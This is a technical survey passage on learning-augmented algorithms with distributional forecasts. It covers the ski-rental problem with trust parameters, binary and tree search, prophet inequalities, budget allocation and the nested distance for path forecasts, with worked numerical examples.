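Combining this ceiling with the earlier guarantee gives a regret of order √b·max(η, 1) or b·log b, whichever is smaller. The ceiling gives little protection in practice. For a machine that costs 10,000 days' rent, the ceiling is about 56,000, while the regret of buying at once never exceeds 10,000.

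### Why the ceiling cannot be lower

Cui and Dinitz prove that any rule with consistency of order √b has regret of order b·log b for some wrong forecasts. Their proof uses a forecast under which waiting one more day remains worthwhile until long after the total rent has passed the purchase price.

When b = 10,000, a skier should wait another day if the chance that the season ends on that day is above 1/b, or 1 in 10,000. The forecast puts this chance at 2/b, or 1 in 5,000, so the probability that the season is still going is multiplied by 1 − 2/b each day. After day 46,052, which is ½·b·ln b, the daily chance that the season ends drops to 1 in 20,000, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. The best rule for this forecast is therefore to rent for 46,052 days. Its expected cost is about 5,000 because the season is very likely to end long before then.

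A skier who buys after B days has an expected cost of about 5,000 × (1 + (1 − 2/b)^B). To come within √b = 100 of the best rule, the skier must wait at least about 19,500 days. If the forecast is wrong and the season lasts a million days, this skier pays 29,500 instead of 10,000. The shortest wait that keeps the loss within √b is about twice the purchase price here and about 3.1 times the purchase price for b = 1,000,000. This multiple keeps growing with the logarithm of b. Choosing the threshold at random helps by at most a constant factor, because a skier whose average loss under the forecast is small must wait about this long at least half the time.

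Under this forecast, Cui and Dinitz's rule buys after 23,124 days, half as long as the best rule waits. If the forecast is exact, their rule costs only about 49 more on average than the best rule.

### Setting the amount of trust

A skier who wants a lower ceiling has to accept a larger loss when the forecast is good. Cui and Dinitz let the skier set this tradeoff with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. Zhao and colleagues warn that some papers use the opposite convention. The skier works out the purchase day as above, then moves it to day λ·b if it falls earlier than that, or to day b/λ if it falls later than that. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, any purchase happens between day 50 and day 200.

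Two limits then apply to the expected cost:

- (1 + λ) × (the best rule's cost + the regret guarantee given above)
- (1 + 1/λ) × the best rule's cost

The second limit holds however large η is. At λ = 1 the skier always buys on day b, which is the classic rule for a skier with no forecast, and pays at most twice the best rule's cost.

The early end of the window matters because these limits are ratios. With b = 100 and a forecast that the season is equally likely to last 2 or 200 days, the skier with λ = 0 buys after 12 days. If the season lasts 13 days, the skier pays 112, whereas renting throughout would have cost 13. The next table gives the results for other settings.

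| λ | Days of renting before buying | Expected cost if the forecast is exact | Highest possible multiple of the hindsight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 57 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 63 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 75.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 99 | 100.5 | 2.0 |

The best rule for this forecast costs 52. The late end of the window, day b/λ, rarely affects when the rule buys. With b = 100, the rule buys after at most 339 days anyway, so this limit matters only if λ is above about 0.29.

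Protecting against a high ratio can raise the cost in money. If the forecast puts all its probability on 20 days and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 instead of after 30 days. In a 1,000-day season, that costs 149 instead of 130.

### Kim and Fan's clamp

Kim and Fan use the same window with a simpler rule, which they call the clamp. The skier takes the plug-in purchase day, adds no delay, and moves it to the nearest day between λ·b and b/λ if it lies outside that window. For every season and every forecast, the cost is at most 1 + 1/λ − 1/b times the hindsight cost. With b = 100 and λ = 0.25, this bound is 4.99 times the hindsight cost.

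Their second bound depends on the error. Write H for the expected hindsight cost under the forecast, and ρ for the clamped rule's forecast cost divided by H. The true expected cost, divided by the true expected hindsight cost, is at most

(ρ + b·η/H) / (1 − η/H)

Because η is multiplied by b, this bound rises very quickly as η grows. For the forecast of 40 or 300 days, equally likely, with b = 100 and λ = 0.25, the plug-in rule buys on day 41. That day lies inside the window, so the clamp doesn't change it. The rule's forecast cost is 90 and H is 70, so ρ is 1.29. If the short season lasts 41 days instead of 40, η is 0.5 and the bound rises to 2.01, close to the true ratio of 140/70.5 = 1.99. Once η passes about 2.5 days, the bound exceeds the fixed guarantee of 4.99 and adds nothing to it.

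The clamp protects the skier from absurd thresholds but not from a threshold just before the likely end of the season. This weakness resembles what Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call brittleness, where an arbitrarily small error can worsen a rule's performance from its consistency guarantee to its robustness guarantee. Adding a delay before applying the window reduces the problem. In the example, Cui and Dinitz's rule with the same λ buys after 50 days, and its true ratio is 95.5/70.5 = 1.35.

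The window also rules out buying at once, which can be the best decision. Kim and Fan illustrate the clamp with λ = 1/3 and a season equally likely to last 2b/3 or 2b days, which is 60 or 180 days for b = 90. They give renting for 60 days and then buying as the best rule, at an expected cost of 105, but buying on the first morning costs only 90. The clamp would move that purchase to day 30 and raise the cost to 119. That is about a third more than necessary even though the forecast is exact, and it is close to the factor of 1 + λ in Cui and Dinitz's first limit.

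### Spreading the purchase over several days

Without a forecast, a skier who draws the purchase day at random can keep the expected cost within about 1.58 times the hindsight cost, compared with 2 for the best fixed day. Kim and Fan also randomise the purchase day, but use a forecast to set the probabilities. The skier fixes a worst-case ratio R, then chooses the probabilities of buying on each day that minimise the expected cost under the forecast, while keeping the expected cost to at most R times the hindsight cost in every possible season.

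With b = 50 and R = 1.7, the skier may pay at most 1.7 on average in a one-day season, which costs 1 in hindsight. Buying on the first day costs 49 more than renting, so its probability can be at most 0.7/49, or about 1.4%. In a very long season, the hindsight cost is 50 and the skier may pay at most 85 on average, so the average wait before buying can be at most 35 days. Similar constraints apply to every season length in between.

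Kim and Fan call their method water-filling. The skier calculates the forecast cost of buying on each day and sets a ceiling on that cost, the water level. The skier then goes through the days in order, assigning as much probability as the constraints allow to each day whose forecast cost is at or below the ceiling. If the probabilities add up to 1, the ceiling is high enough, and the skier tries a lower one. Otherwise the skier raises it. Repeatedly halving the range of possible ceilings finds the lowest one that works.

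If the forecast cost rises with every day of waiting, the best distribution is the one that buys as early as the constraints permit. The probability of having bought by day x is then

(R − 1) × ((b/(b − 1))^x − 1)

until it reaches 1. With b = 50 and R = 1.7, that happens on day 44. For less regular forecasts, the lowest ceiling does not necessarily give the lowest average cost, so the result may fall somewhat short of the best.

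### Results of the experiments

Kim and Fan tested water-filling with b = 50 and R = 1.7 on five season distributions, assuming exact forecasts. They compared it with two versions of the randomised rule for point forecasts that Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar designed in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*. Kim and Fan adapted both versions to use only the forecast probability that the season lasts at least 50 days. The table gives each rule's expected cost divided by that of the best fixed threshold.

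| Season | Water-filling | Better of the two comparison rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (70%) or 120 days (30%) | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Geometric, with a 5% chance of ending each day | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Roughly normal, mean 50, standard deviation 12 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Evenly spread over 1 to 100 days | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Evenly spread over 1 to 200 days | 1.33 | 1.35 |

Kim and Fan put the improvement at roughly 5 to 20%. It is 16% for the season with two peaks, 9% for the geometric one and 6% for the normal one, but just over 1% for the two even spreads. The gain is largest where the shape of the forecast adds information beyond the chance of passing 50 days. In the two-peaked case, the best rule rents for 30 days and then buys, at an average cost of 45, compared with about 47 for water-filling and 56 for the better comparison rule.

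The worst-case guarantee can add much more to the cost than water-filling saves. If the season is equally likely to last any number of days from 1 to 200, the best rule is to buy at once for 50. Water-filling costs about 67 on average, even with an exact forecast, because keeping the ratio to 1.7 in short seasons rarely allows a purchase on the first day.

Kim and Fan also tested the rules with wrong forecasts. The true season was roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 90 days and a standard deviation of 12. They made each forecast by moving probability at random, up to a given Earth Mover's distance, and averaged the results over 25 forecasts for each distance. Water-filling did best at every distance and got only slightly worse as the error grew.

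This test is fairly mild. A true season almost never ends before day 50, so buying early is right regardless of the forecast's details, and random moves rarely put a season's end just on the wrong side of a likely purchase day. The examples with 40-day and 41-day seasons show that a small error in the wrong place can cost nearly the whole price of the skis, and the experiment does not measure that risk.

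### Two benchmarks

The guarantees of Kim and Fan and of Cui and Dinitz cannot be ranked by comparing the numbers. Zhao and colleagues point out that such error curves are comparable only when the definition of error, the scaling and the benchmark all match. Both pairs use η as the measure of error, but Kim and Fan divide the skier's cost by the hindsight cost, whereas Cui and Dinitz compare it with the cost of the best rule for the true distribution. In their main result, Cui and Dinitz also subtract the benchmark instead of dividing by it.

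In the earlier example of a season equally likely to last b/2 or 2b days, a skier who follows the best rule has a regret of zero but a ratio of 1.33.

Kim and Fan's experiments also mix two benchmarks. The limit of 1.7 is relative to the best choice in hindsight, while the ratios in the table are relative to the best fixed threshold. A ratio of 1.04 therefore means the skier pays 4% more than under the best rule for a skier who knows the exact distribution, and it can't be compared directly with the limit of 1.7.

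When the true season has only one possible length, the best rule's cost equals the hindsight cost, so the ratios are directly comparable. Cui and Dinitz's 1 + 1/λ is then almost the same as Kim and Fan's 1 + 1/λ − 1/b, as expected for two rules with the same window.

### Choosing λ

The skier has to choose λ before the season starts, when the size of the error is still unknown. One way is to start from the worst outcome the skier could afford. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, note that a fixed threshold keeps the cost within r times the hindsight cost exactly when it lies between b/(r − 1) and b·(r − 1). This is the same window as before, with λ = 1/(r − 1). A skier who could afford to pay three times the hindsight cost should set λ to 0.5, and one who could afford five times should set it to 0.25.

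Every threshold inside the window meets the guarantee, so the skier can use the forecast to choose among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest ways to make this choice more cautiously. In one, the skier minimises the average cost over only the worst share of outcomes. With b = 100, r = 5 and the forecast of 40 or 300 days, a skier who averages over all outcomes buys just after day 40, at an expected cost of 90. A skier who considers only the worse half of the outcomes buys on day 25, because that costs 125 and buying just after day 40 costs 140. If the skier has no confidence in the forecast and cares equally about every possible season, the distance criterion of Angelopoulos and colleagues leads to buying at time b.

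A skier who has kept the forecasts for past seasons can also use them to choose λ, by calculating what each value would have cost and picking the cheapest one whose worst case is affordable. The record must include some bad forecasts, or the comparison will always favour trusting the forecast. Suppose that a forecast of 2 or 200 days is usually right, but that when it is wrong the season lasts 30 days. With λ = 0 (full trust), the skier pays 57 on average when the forecast is right and 112 when it is wrong. With λ = 0.5, the averages are 75.5 and 30. Full trust is cheaper on average only if the forecast is right more than 82% of the time.

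Benomar and Perchet similarly measure a point forecast's reliability by the chance that it leads to the right decision. They find that rules with the same consistency and robustness can differ in how smoothly they respond to errors, and that the smoothest rules perform somewhat worse on average. A skier with a reliable forecaster may therefore prefer a less smooth rule.

### Signs that the forecast is too poor to use

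The clearest sign that buying at once is the safer choice is an estimate of η above about 5% of the purchase price b, with both measured in days' rent. Above that level, the guarantee for the delay rule with known η, 4√(b·η) + 2η, exceeds b, so buying at once has a better guarantee. For b = 100, the limit is about 5 days. Even with 400 seasons on record, the shop in the earlier example could only establish that η was at most 12.9 days. That bound would justify the delay rule for skis costing more than about 255 days' rent, but not for skis costing 100.

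The skier can also count how often seasons last beyond day U + √b. If the forecasts are good, this should happen in about one season in √b or fewer. Suppose b = 100 and 30% of a long run of seasons last beyond that day. Then, by the same lemma as before, η averages at least 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2 days. The earlier formula gives a guarantee of about 61 for η = 2, so the forecast may still be worth using. If 60% of seasons last beyond that day, η averages at least 5 days and the forecast is not worth using.

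Large revisions to a forecast are another warning sign. If two forecasts for the same season are more than 10 days apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them exceeds the 5-day error limit. A skier with b = 100 who cannot tell which one is wrong should not rely on either.

Finally, the skier can add up what the forecast-based rule would have cost over past seasons and compare the total with two rules that need no forecast, buying at once and buying on day b. If the forecast-based rule costs more than either of them over a long record, the skier should use the cheaper of those two until the forecasts improve.

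## Decisions and forecasts that run over several steps

A skier who chooses every morning whether to rent or buy can settle all those choices in advance by picking the day on which to buy, because each morning reveals only that the season has not ended. Other decisions depend on what each step reveals. Someone looking for a name in a sorted list learns from each comparison where to look next, and someone selling a house sees each offer before deciding whether to wait for another. Forecast errors measured by the Earth Mover's distance affect these two problems very differently. In a search, an error sixteen times larger adds only a few steps. With a forecast of a whole price path, an error close to zero can lead to a loss of half the amount at stake.

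### Searching a sorted list

Suppose a list holds keys in increasing order and a searcher wants the position of one of them. Comparing the target with any key shows whether the target is at that key's position, before it or after it, so each comparison is a threshold question about the target's position. Binary search compares the target with the middle key of the remaining range, which halves the range each time, so a list of a million keys takes at most 20 comparisons.

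A forecast of the target's position can reduce this. The searcher compares with the median of the forecast, discards the side that the target is not on, and repeats with the median of what is left. Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions*, call this bisection. If the forecast is exact, it takes at most H(p) + 1 comparisons on average, where H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution:

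H(p) = sum of p(x)·log₂(1/p(x)) over all positions x

The entropy H(p) measures, in bits, how uncertain the position is. It is 0 when the position is certain, 3 when eight positions are equally likely, and about 20 when a million are. No comparison-based method can average fewer than H(p)/3 comparisons.

Bisection can be very slow when the forecast is inaccurate. Suppose the forecast gives position 1 a probability of 1/2, with the probability halving at each later position. The forecast's median over the remaining positions is then always the first one, so the searcher checks the keys one at a time and needs 1,000 comparisons to find a target at position 1,000.

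Dinitz and colleagues avoid this by alternating bisection with ordinary binary search near the ends of the remaining range. Their algorithm works in rounds, numbered from 0. In round i:

1. Make 2^i comparisons by bisection.
2. Check whether the target is within d = 2^(2^i) positions of either end of the remaining range, which takes at most two comparisons. If it is, find it by binary search there. If not, discard both strips and start the next round.

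The width d takes the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The searcher looks near the ends of the remaining range because a slightly wrong forecast leaves the target very close to one of them. Bisection closes in on the place where the forecast puts the target. If the target is really a few positions away, a comparison soon shows that it is on the other side of a cut, and that cut becomes an end of the remaining range.

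Suppose the list has a million keys, the forecast puts all its probability on position 300,000, and the target is at 300,016, so η is 16. The first comparison rules out position 300,000, which leaves the forecast with no probability in the remaining range, so bisection next compares the target with the middle key of that range.

| Round | Bisection comparisons | Strip checked at each end | Result | Comparisons in the round |
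|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 positions | Target lies further in | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 positions | Target lies further in | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 positions | Target is in the lower strip | 10 |

The total is 17 comparisons, only slightly fewer than the 20 for plain binary search. With the same error in a list of a trillion keys, the search would still take 17 comparisons, while plain binary search would take 40.

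Dinitz and colleagues used wider strips in their experiments, starting at 256 positions. With these, the searcher in the example would need at most 11 comparisons. Someone with only a point forecast could do as well by checking 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions away from it, which takes at most 9 comparisons for any target up to 16 positions away.

#### Where a point forecast fails

A target that is equally likely to be at position 250,000 or 750,000 has an entropy of one bit. Bisection tries one of the two positions and then, if necessary, the other, for an average of 1.5 comparisons. A search from a point forecast starts at a single position, and wherever that is, the target is at least 250,000 positions away at least half the time. Doubling the step to cover that distance takes about 18 comparisons, so the average is at least about 9. Dinitz and colleagues use this example to show that no way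 of reducing the forecast to one position, whether by taking its most likely value or by drawing at random, can match a search that uses the full distribution.

#### Why the cost grows with the logarithm of the error

Dinitz and colleagues prove that the expected number of comparisons is at most

4·H(p) + 8·max(log₂ η + 2, 1) + 8

which is of order H(p) + log η. Their proof looks at a target at position i with true probability p(i). Each bisection step at least halves the forecast probability in the remaining range. After about log₂(1/p(i)) steps, the forecast therefore leaves less than p(i)/2 there. Averaged over all targets, the comparisons up to this point add up to a multiple of H(p), apart from a constant.

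If the search is still going, the forecast has put too little probability near the target. Any transport plan must then move at least p(i)/2 from position i to somewhere outside the range, which is at least D(i) away, the distance from the target to the nearer end. So η is at least half the sum of p(i)·D(i) over such targets. Because the strips widen so quickly, the searcher reaches a target at distance D(i) after a number of comparisons proportional to log D(i). The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average number of these comparisons is at most a constant multiple of log η.

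The constants are large. When η = 16 and the position is certain, the limit is 56 comparisons, against 17 in the example and 20 for plain binary search. For a list of a million keys, the limit is below 20 only if η is under about 0.7 positions and the entropy is under one bit.

No algorithm can do better than order log η, though. If the forecast is spread evenly over 1,024 positions and the target is always at one particular position among them, the forecast error η is at most about 1,000 positions. The searcher still has to tell 1,024 candidates apart, which takes about ten comparisons.

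#### How it performs

The same method can build a search tree, a fixed plan of comparisons for looking up many keys, from a forecast of which keys people will want. Dinitz and colleagues tested this on records of who answered questions on three websites, with older records as the forecast and newer ones as the truth. On AskUbuntu and SuperUser, their algorithm used 20–25% fewer comparisons than the other methods. On StackOverflow, it used about 10% more than bisection.

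They also tried a simpler protection, running bisection on an equal mix of the forecast and the uniform distribution. In a list of a million keys, this never takes more than 22 comparisons, because every position keeps at least one two-millionth of the probability. In tests with simulated keys, the number of comparisons it needed rose more gradually than plain bisection's as the forecast got worse, but on the real data it was only slightly better than plain bisection.

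### Searching a tree

A sorted list is the simplest case of a tree, a network in which exactly one path joins any two points. A searcher in a tree asks about a point and learns which of its neighbours leads towards the target. Without a forecast, the searcher can find the target in order log n questions by repeatedly asking about a centroid of the remaining tree, a point whose removal leaves no branch with more than half of that tree. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz and Dong, 2026) extends the list algorithm to trees, with η measured in steps along the tree.

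Unlike the remaining part of a list, which has two ends, the remaining part of a tree can have many points where earlier questions cut it off, and searching outwards from each would take too long. Dinitz and Dong ask about centroids of these cut-off points, which halves their number each time, until at most two are left. They prove that one of the points left is at least as close to the target as any of the original cut-off points, so searching from both is enough.

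The expected number of questions is then of order H(p) + k·log η, where k is the tree's pathwidth, which measures how heavily it branches and equals 1 for a list. The factor k appears because a branching tree has many more places within a given distance of the forecast than a list does. Dinitz and Dong prove a matching lower bound. They also note that running plain centroid search alongside the algorithm, and stopping when either finds the target, keeps the number of questions to order log n however bad the forecast is.

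The benefit of a forecast shrinks quickly as the factor k grows. One test tree, taken from the US road network, has 126,146 points and a pathwidth of k = 7. Plain centroid search takes about 17 questions on this tree. Without its constants and entropy term, the bound for search with a forecast is 7·log₂ η, which is below 17 only if η is below about 5 steps. The longest path in the tree has 936 steps.

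In the experiments, the algorithm needed substantially fewer questions than a searcher who trusted the forecast completely when the forecast was bad, and more when it was exact. Neither comparison shows how much a forecast helps. The true targets were spread evenly over half of the points, so even an exact forecast removed only one of about 17 bits of uncertainty.

### Accepting one of several offers

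A seller receives n offers one after another and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If the offers are independent and the seller knows their distributions, the seller can find the best rule by working backwards. Suppose there are three offers, each spread evenly between 0 and 100. The last is worth 50 on average, so the seller should accept the second if it is at least 50. With two offers left, the seller can therefore expect 62.5 on average, and so should accept the first if it is at least 62.5. This rule earns 69.5 on average.

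The plug-in rule is much safer here than it was for posted prices, although both use thresholds. With a posted price, the seller loses the whole sale if the buyer's limit is one cent too low. A seller who refuses an offer one cent below the threshold still has the chance of later offers, and the threshold is the price at which an offer is worth exactly as much as that chance. The value of seeing an offer x is the larger of x and the value of continuing, so it has Lipschitz constant 1 in x.

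If each offer's forecast is η from the truth, every round therefore adds at most η to the error in the expected reward, and after n rounds the error is at most n·η. Applying this to the plug-in rule and then to the best rule gives

regret ≤ 2·n·η

If the forecast for all three offers is 2 too high, the limit on regret is 12. The actual regret is only 0.03, because the thresholds rise by 2 and an offer between the old and new thresholds is worth nearly the same as continuing.

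#### Competing with a prophet

Most research on this problem uses the hindsight benchmark, comparing the seller with a prophet who sees all the offers in advance and takes the best. A guarantee that the seller earns some share of the prophet's expected reward is called a prophet inequality.

Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that one threshold is enough to earn half. Let m be the expected value of the best offer, and suppose the seller accepts the first offer of at least τ. Let q be the chance that some offer reaches τ. The seller then earns τ with probability q, plus whatever the accepted offer is worth above τ. Any given offer comes before the seller with probability at least 1 − q, so this excess averages at least (1 − q)·(m − τ). Hence

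expected reward ≥ q·τ + (1 − q)·(m − τ)

With τ = m/2, both terms have the same factor and the reward is at least m/2, whatever q is. No rule can guarantee a larger share of m when the offers have different distributions. If the first offer is always 1 and the second is 100 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, every rule earns 1 on average, while the prophet earns 1.99.

This threshold depends on the forecast only through m, so the Earth Mover's distance directly bounds the loss from forecast error. If the forecast distribution of the best offer is at distance η from the true distribution, its mean is off by at most η, the threshold is off by at most η/2, and the seller earns at least (m − η)/2.

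Sellers can do better when all the offers come from one distribution. If the seller knows that distribution, the best possible guarantee is about 0.745 of the prophet's reward. *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (2026) shows that a seller who knows only m can get close to this by using a threshold that falls over time. It also proves that no rule that uses only m and fixes its thresholds in advance can guarantee more than 0.742. When the offers have different distributions but arrive in random order, a seller who knows only m can guarantee at least 0.690, which is more than the 0.688 that earlier work achieved using the full distributions.

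#### Which distribution the error refers to

If the seller instead sets τ at the median of the best offer, the natural measure of error is the Kolmogorov distance. If the forecast of the best offer has a Kolmogorov distance of η from the truth, the true chance q is between 0.5 − η and 0.5 + η, and the inequality above guarantees the seller at least 0.5 − η of the prophet's reward.

The guarantee is false if η is read as the error in the distribution of a single offer. Suppose there are 100 offers and the forecast chance that a single offer falls below τ is 0.9931, so the forecast chance that all 100 do is 0.5. If the true chance for a single offer is 0.9831, an error of only 0.01, the true chance that all 100 fall below τ is 0.18.

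Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, prove that no better rule can fix this. Suppose the forecast is that all n offers are worthless, but a few of them, c on average, are worth something. The total variation distance for a single offer is at most c/n, which is tiny when n is large. Yet the forecast contains no information about the valuable offers, so the seller is in the same position as someone with no forecast.

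For such a seller, the best strategy in the worst case is to refuse the first 37% of offers and then accept the first that beats all earlier ones. This is the solution to the secretary problem, and it earns 1/e, or about 0.37, of the prophet's reward. Kehne and Kesselheim show that for large enough c, no rule can guarantee noticeably more, even one that uses the early offers to check the forecast.

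Their result does not contradict the regret limit of 2·n·η, because that limit is an amount of money, not a share. If offers lie between 0 and 1, η in this example can be as large as c/n, which makes the limit as large as 2c. Since the prophet's reward is at most 1, the limit rules nothing out. Kehne and Kesselheim note the same contrast with earlier work by Paul Dütting and Thomas Kesselheim, who also allowed for inaccurate distributions of offers between 0 and 1. Their guarantees subtract an amount that depends on the error and the number of offers.

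#### Hedging against a worthless forecast

Kehne and Kesselheim also give a rule for a seller who doesn't know whether the forecast is exact or worthless. It has three phases. The seller refuses everything in the first phase. In the second, the seller accepts an offer that beats all earlier ones and also passes a threshold drawn from the forecast. In the third, beating all earlier offers is enough. The seller chooses how much of the prophet's reward to secure against a worthless forecast, and this fixes the lengths of the phases. The table follows from their formulas, for a large number of offers:

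| Share secured if the forecast is worthless | Refuse everything until | Use the forecast until | Share secured if the forecast is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 89% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 77% | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 61% | 0.60 |
| 0.37 | 37% | 37% | 0.37 |

In this family of rules, a little protection brings no loss, since the last column rises at first. A seller who secured 0.2 by tossing a weighted coin between the best rule for an exact forecast and the secretary rule would secure only 0.54 for an exact forecast, compared with 0.66 here. Kehne and Kesselheim prove that no rule can secure both 0.745 and 0.37, so some loss is unavoidable.

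### Spending a budget over time

A firm with limited capacity faces a similar problem repeatedly. Suppose it can serve 50 of the next 100 customers, learns what each is worth on arrival, and must accept or refuse each one immediately. The usual policy is to set a threshold λ and accept every customer worth at least λ until capacity runs out.

For any choice of λ, no plan can earn more on average than

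50·λ + the sum over customers of the average of max(X − λ, 0)

where X is what the customer is worth, because each accepted customer brings in at most λ plus any excess over it. The function max(X − λ, 0) has Lipschitz constant 1. The forecast's version of this limit is therefore off by at most the sum of the Earth Mover's distances for the individual customers, so the forecast gives a reliable estimate of what the capacity is worth.

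The forecast is less reliable for setting the bar, because the number of accepted customers jumps at λ. Suppose half of the customers are forecast to be worth 10 and half 6. A bar of 10 should then earn about 500. If the better customers are really worth 9.99, the distance is 0.005 per customer and 0.5 in total, but the firm serves nobody and earns nothing.

A bar of 8 would have avoided this, but a firm that doesn't know where the lumps are can still protect itself by moving the bar after each customer. The plan is to use half a unit of capacity per customer, so the firm lowers the bar by 0.1 after each refusal and raises it by 0.1 after each acceptance. In the example, the bar drops to 9.9 after the first customer and then stays mostly below 9.99. On average, the firm turns away only about 4 of the 50 better customers. With a hundred times as many customers and steps of 0.01, it turns away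 about ten times as many better customers, so the loss per customer shrinks over a longer season if the firm also takes smaller steps.

### Two paths that look alike

Each offer and each customer above was independent of the others. When early values carry information about later ones, the forecast has to be a distribution over whole paths. We can measure the distance between two paths by adding up the absolute differences at each step, and define the Earth Mover's distance between two distributions of paths as before. But two distributions that are very close by this measure can still call for quite different decisions.

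Suppose someone must sell an asset today or tomorrow, with prices measured from a reference price. Under model A, today's price is 0, and tomorrow's is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Under model B, today's price is e or −e with equal probability, where e is a small positive number, and tomorrow's is 1 after e and −1 after −e. The optimal transport plan matches paths with the same final price and moves today's price by e, so the Earth Mover's distance between the models is e.

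The best selling decisions have very different values:

- Under A, today's price is 0 and tomorrow's averages 0, so no rule earns more than 0.
- Under B, today's price reveals tomorrow's. The seller sells at once after seeing −e and waits for 1 after seeing e, which earns (1 − e)/2 on average.

With e = 0.01, the distance is 0.01 and the values are 0 and 0.495. Checking the forecast one day at a time would not reveal the problem either, because the two models are 0.01 apart today and identical tomorrow.

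If A is the forecast and B is the truth, a seller who sells today has a regret of 0.495. The opposite mistake, forecasting a signal where there is none, can also cause large regret. Suppose B is the forecast, but in truth today's price of e or −e is independent of tomorrow's. The distance is again e. If waiting costs 0.4, a seller who relies on the forecast still waits after a price of e, expecting to gain 0.6. Waiting actually loses 0.4 on average, so the regret is (0.4 + e)/2, or about 0.2.

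### The nested distance

The transport plan that makes the distance between A and B small uses tomorrow's price to match today's. It sends today's price of 0 to e if tomorrow's price will be 1, and to −e if it will be −1. The nested distance, also called the adapted Wasserstein distance, allows only plans that match the two paths up to any day without using what either path does afterwards. It is the smallest average distance between matched paths under any such plan. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler developed it for planning problems with several stages.

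For two steps, we can calculate it as an ordinary transport problem for the first step, in which the cost of matching x with y includes the distance between what can follow them:

nested distance = smallest sum of π(x, y)·[ |x − y| + W1(future after x, future after y) ]

In the example, the plan must match a price of 0 today with e or −e. After 0, tomorrow's price is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whereas after e it is certainly 1. The distance between these two distributions is 1, and the same holds for −e. The nested distance is therefore 1 + e, which is 1.01 when e is 0.01, compared with an ordinary distance of 0.01. For more steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

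The restriction rules out some transport plans, so the nested distance is never smaller than the ordinary one. When the steps are independent, the distribution of the future after x is the same for every x, and the nested distance is the sum of the distances for the separate steps. This is why the error in the offers problem added up from round to round.

#### What it guarantees

For selling problems like this one, the best achievable values under two models differ by at most the models' nested distance. This holds because a seller facing model B can use a good rule for model A. Each day the seller sees B's price, draws a matching price for A from the plan, and sells when the rule for A would. The draw is possible because the plan depends only on what has happened so far. The seller's average reward differs from the rule's average reward under A by at most the average total distance between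 the matched paths. Swapping the models gives the limit in the other direction.

This guarantee applies to the value of the best rule, not to the value of the plug-in rule. Suppose B is the forecast and the truth is its mirror image, in which a price of −e today is followed by 1 and a price of e is followed by −1. The plan can match e with −e, which are 2e apart, and the futures then agree exactly, so the nested distance is only 0.02. The best values are also nearly equal, at 0.495 under the forecast and 0.505 under the truth. But a seller who follows the forecast waits when the price is about to fall and sells when it is about to rise, earning −0.505 on average, a regret of 1.01.

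The trouble is again a jump. In the forecast, the expected price tomorrow goes from −1 to 1 as today's price passes from −e to e. If the forecast has no such jumps, so that tomorrow's expected price changes by at most L per unit of today's price, the plug-in rule for the two-day problem has

regret ≤ (the larger of L and 1) × nested distance

The seller loses at most the error in tomorrow's expected price, given today's price. Part of that error comes from the gap between today's matched prices, multiplied by L, and the rest comes from the distance between the matched futures. In the mirror-image example, L is 100, so the limit on the loss is 2, which gives little protection.

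#### Past paths as a forecast

Past records of a single outcome make a reasonable forecast, but past records of whole paths do not, unless the forecaster groups them. Suppose a seller has 1,000 recorded pairs of prices. Today's price is always very close to 0, and tomorrow's is spread evenly between −1 and 1, independent of today's. No two recorded prices for today are exactly the same, so each is followed by a single known price for tomorrow. If the seller uses the records directly as the forecast, today's price seems to determine tomorrow's, and the average reward under the forecast is about 0.25, when the true value is close to zero.

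Grouping the records by today's price helps. If the seller sorts them into ten groups of 100 and uses the average of tomorrow's price within each group, the promised reward falls to about 0.02. Adding records without grouping does not help, because every new path has its own first price. Wide groups can hide a real signal, as they would in model B if e and −e fell in the same group, so the seller needs enough records to keep the groups narrow.
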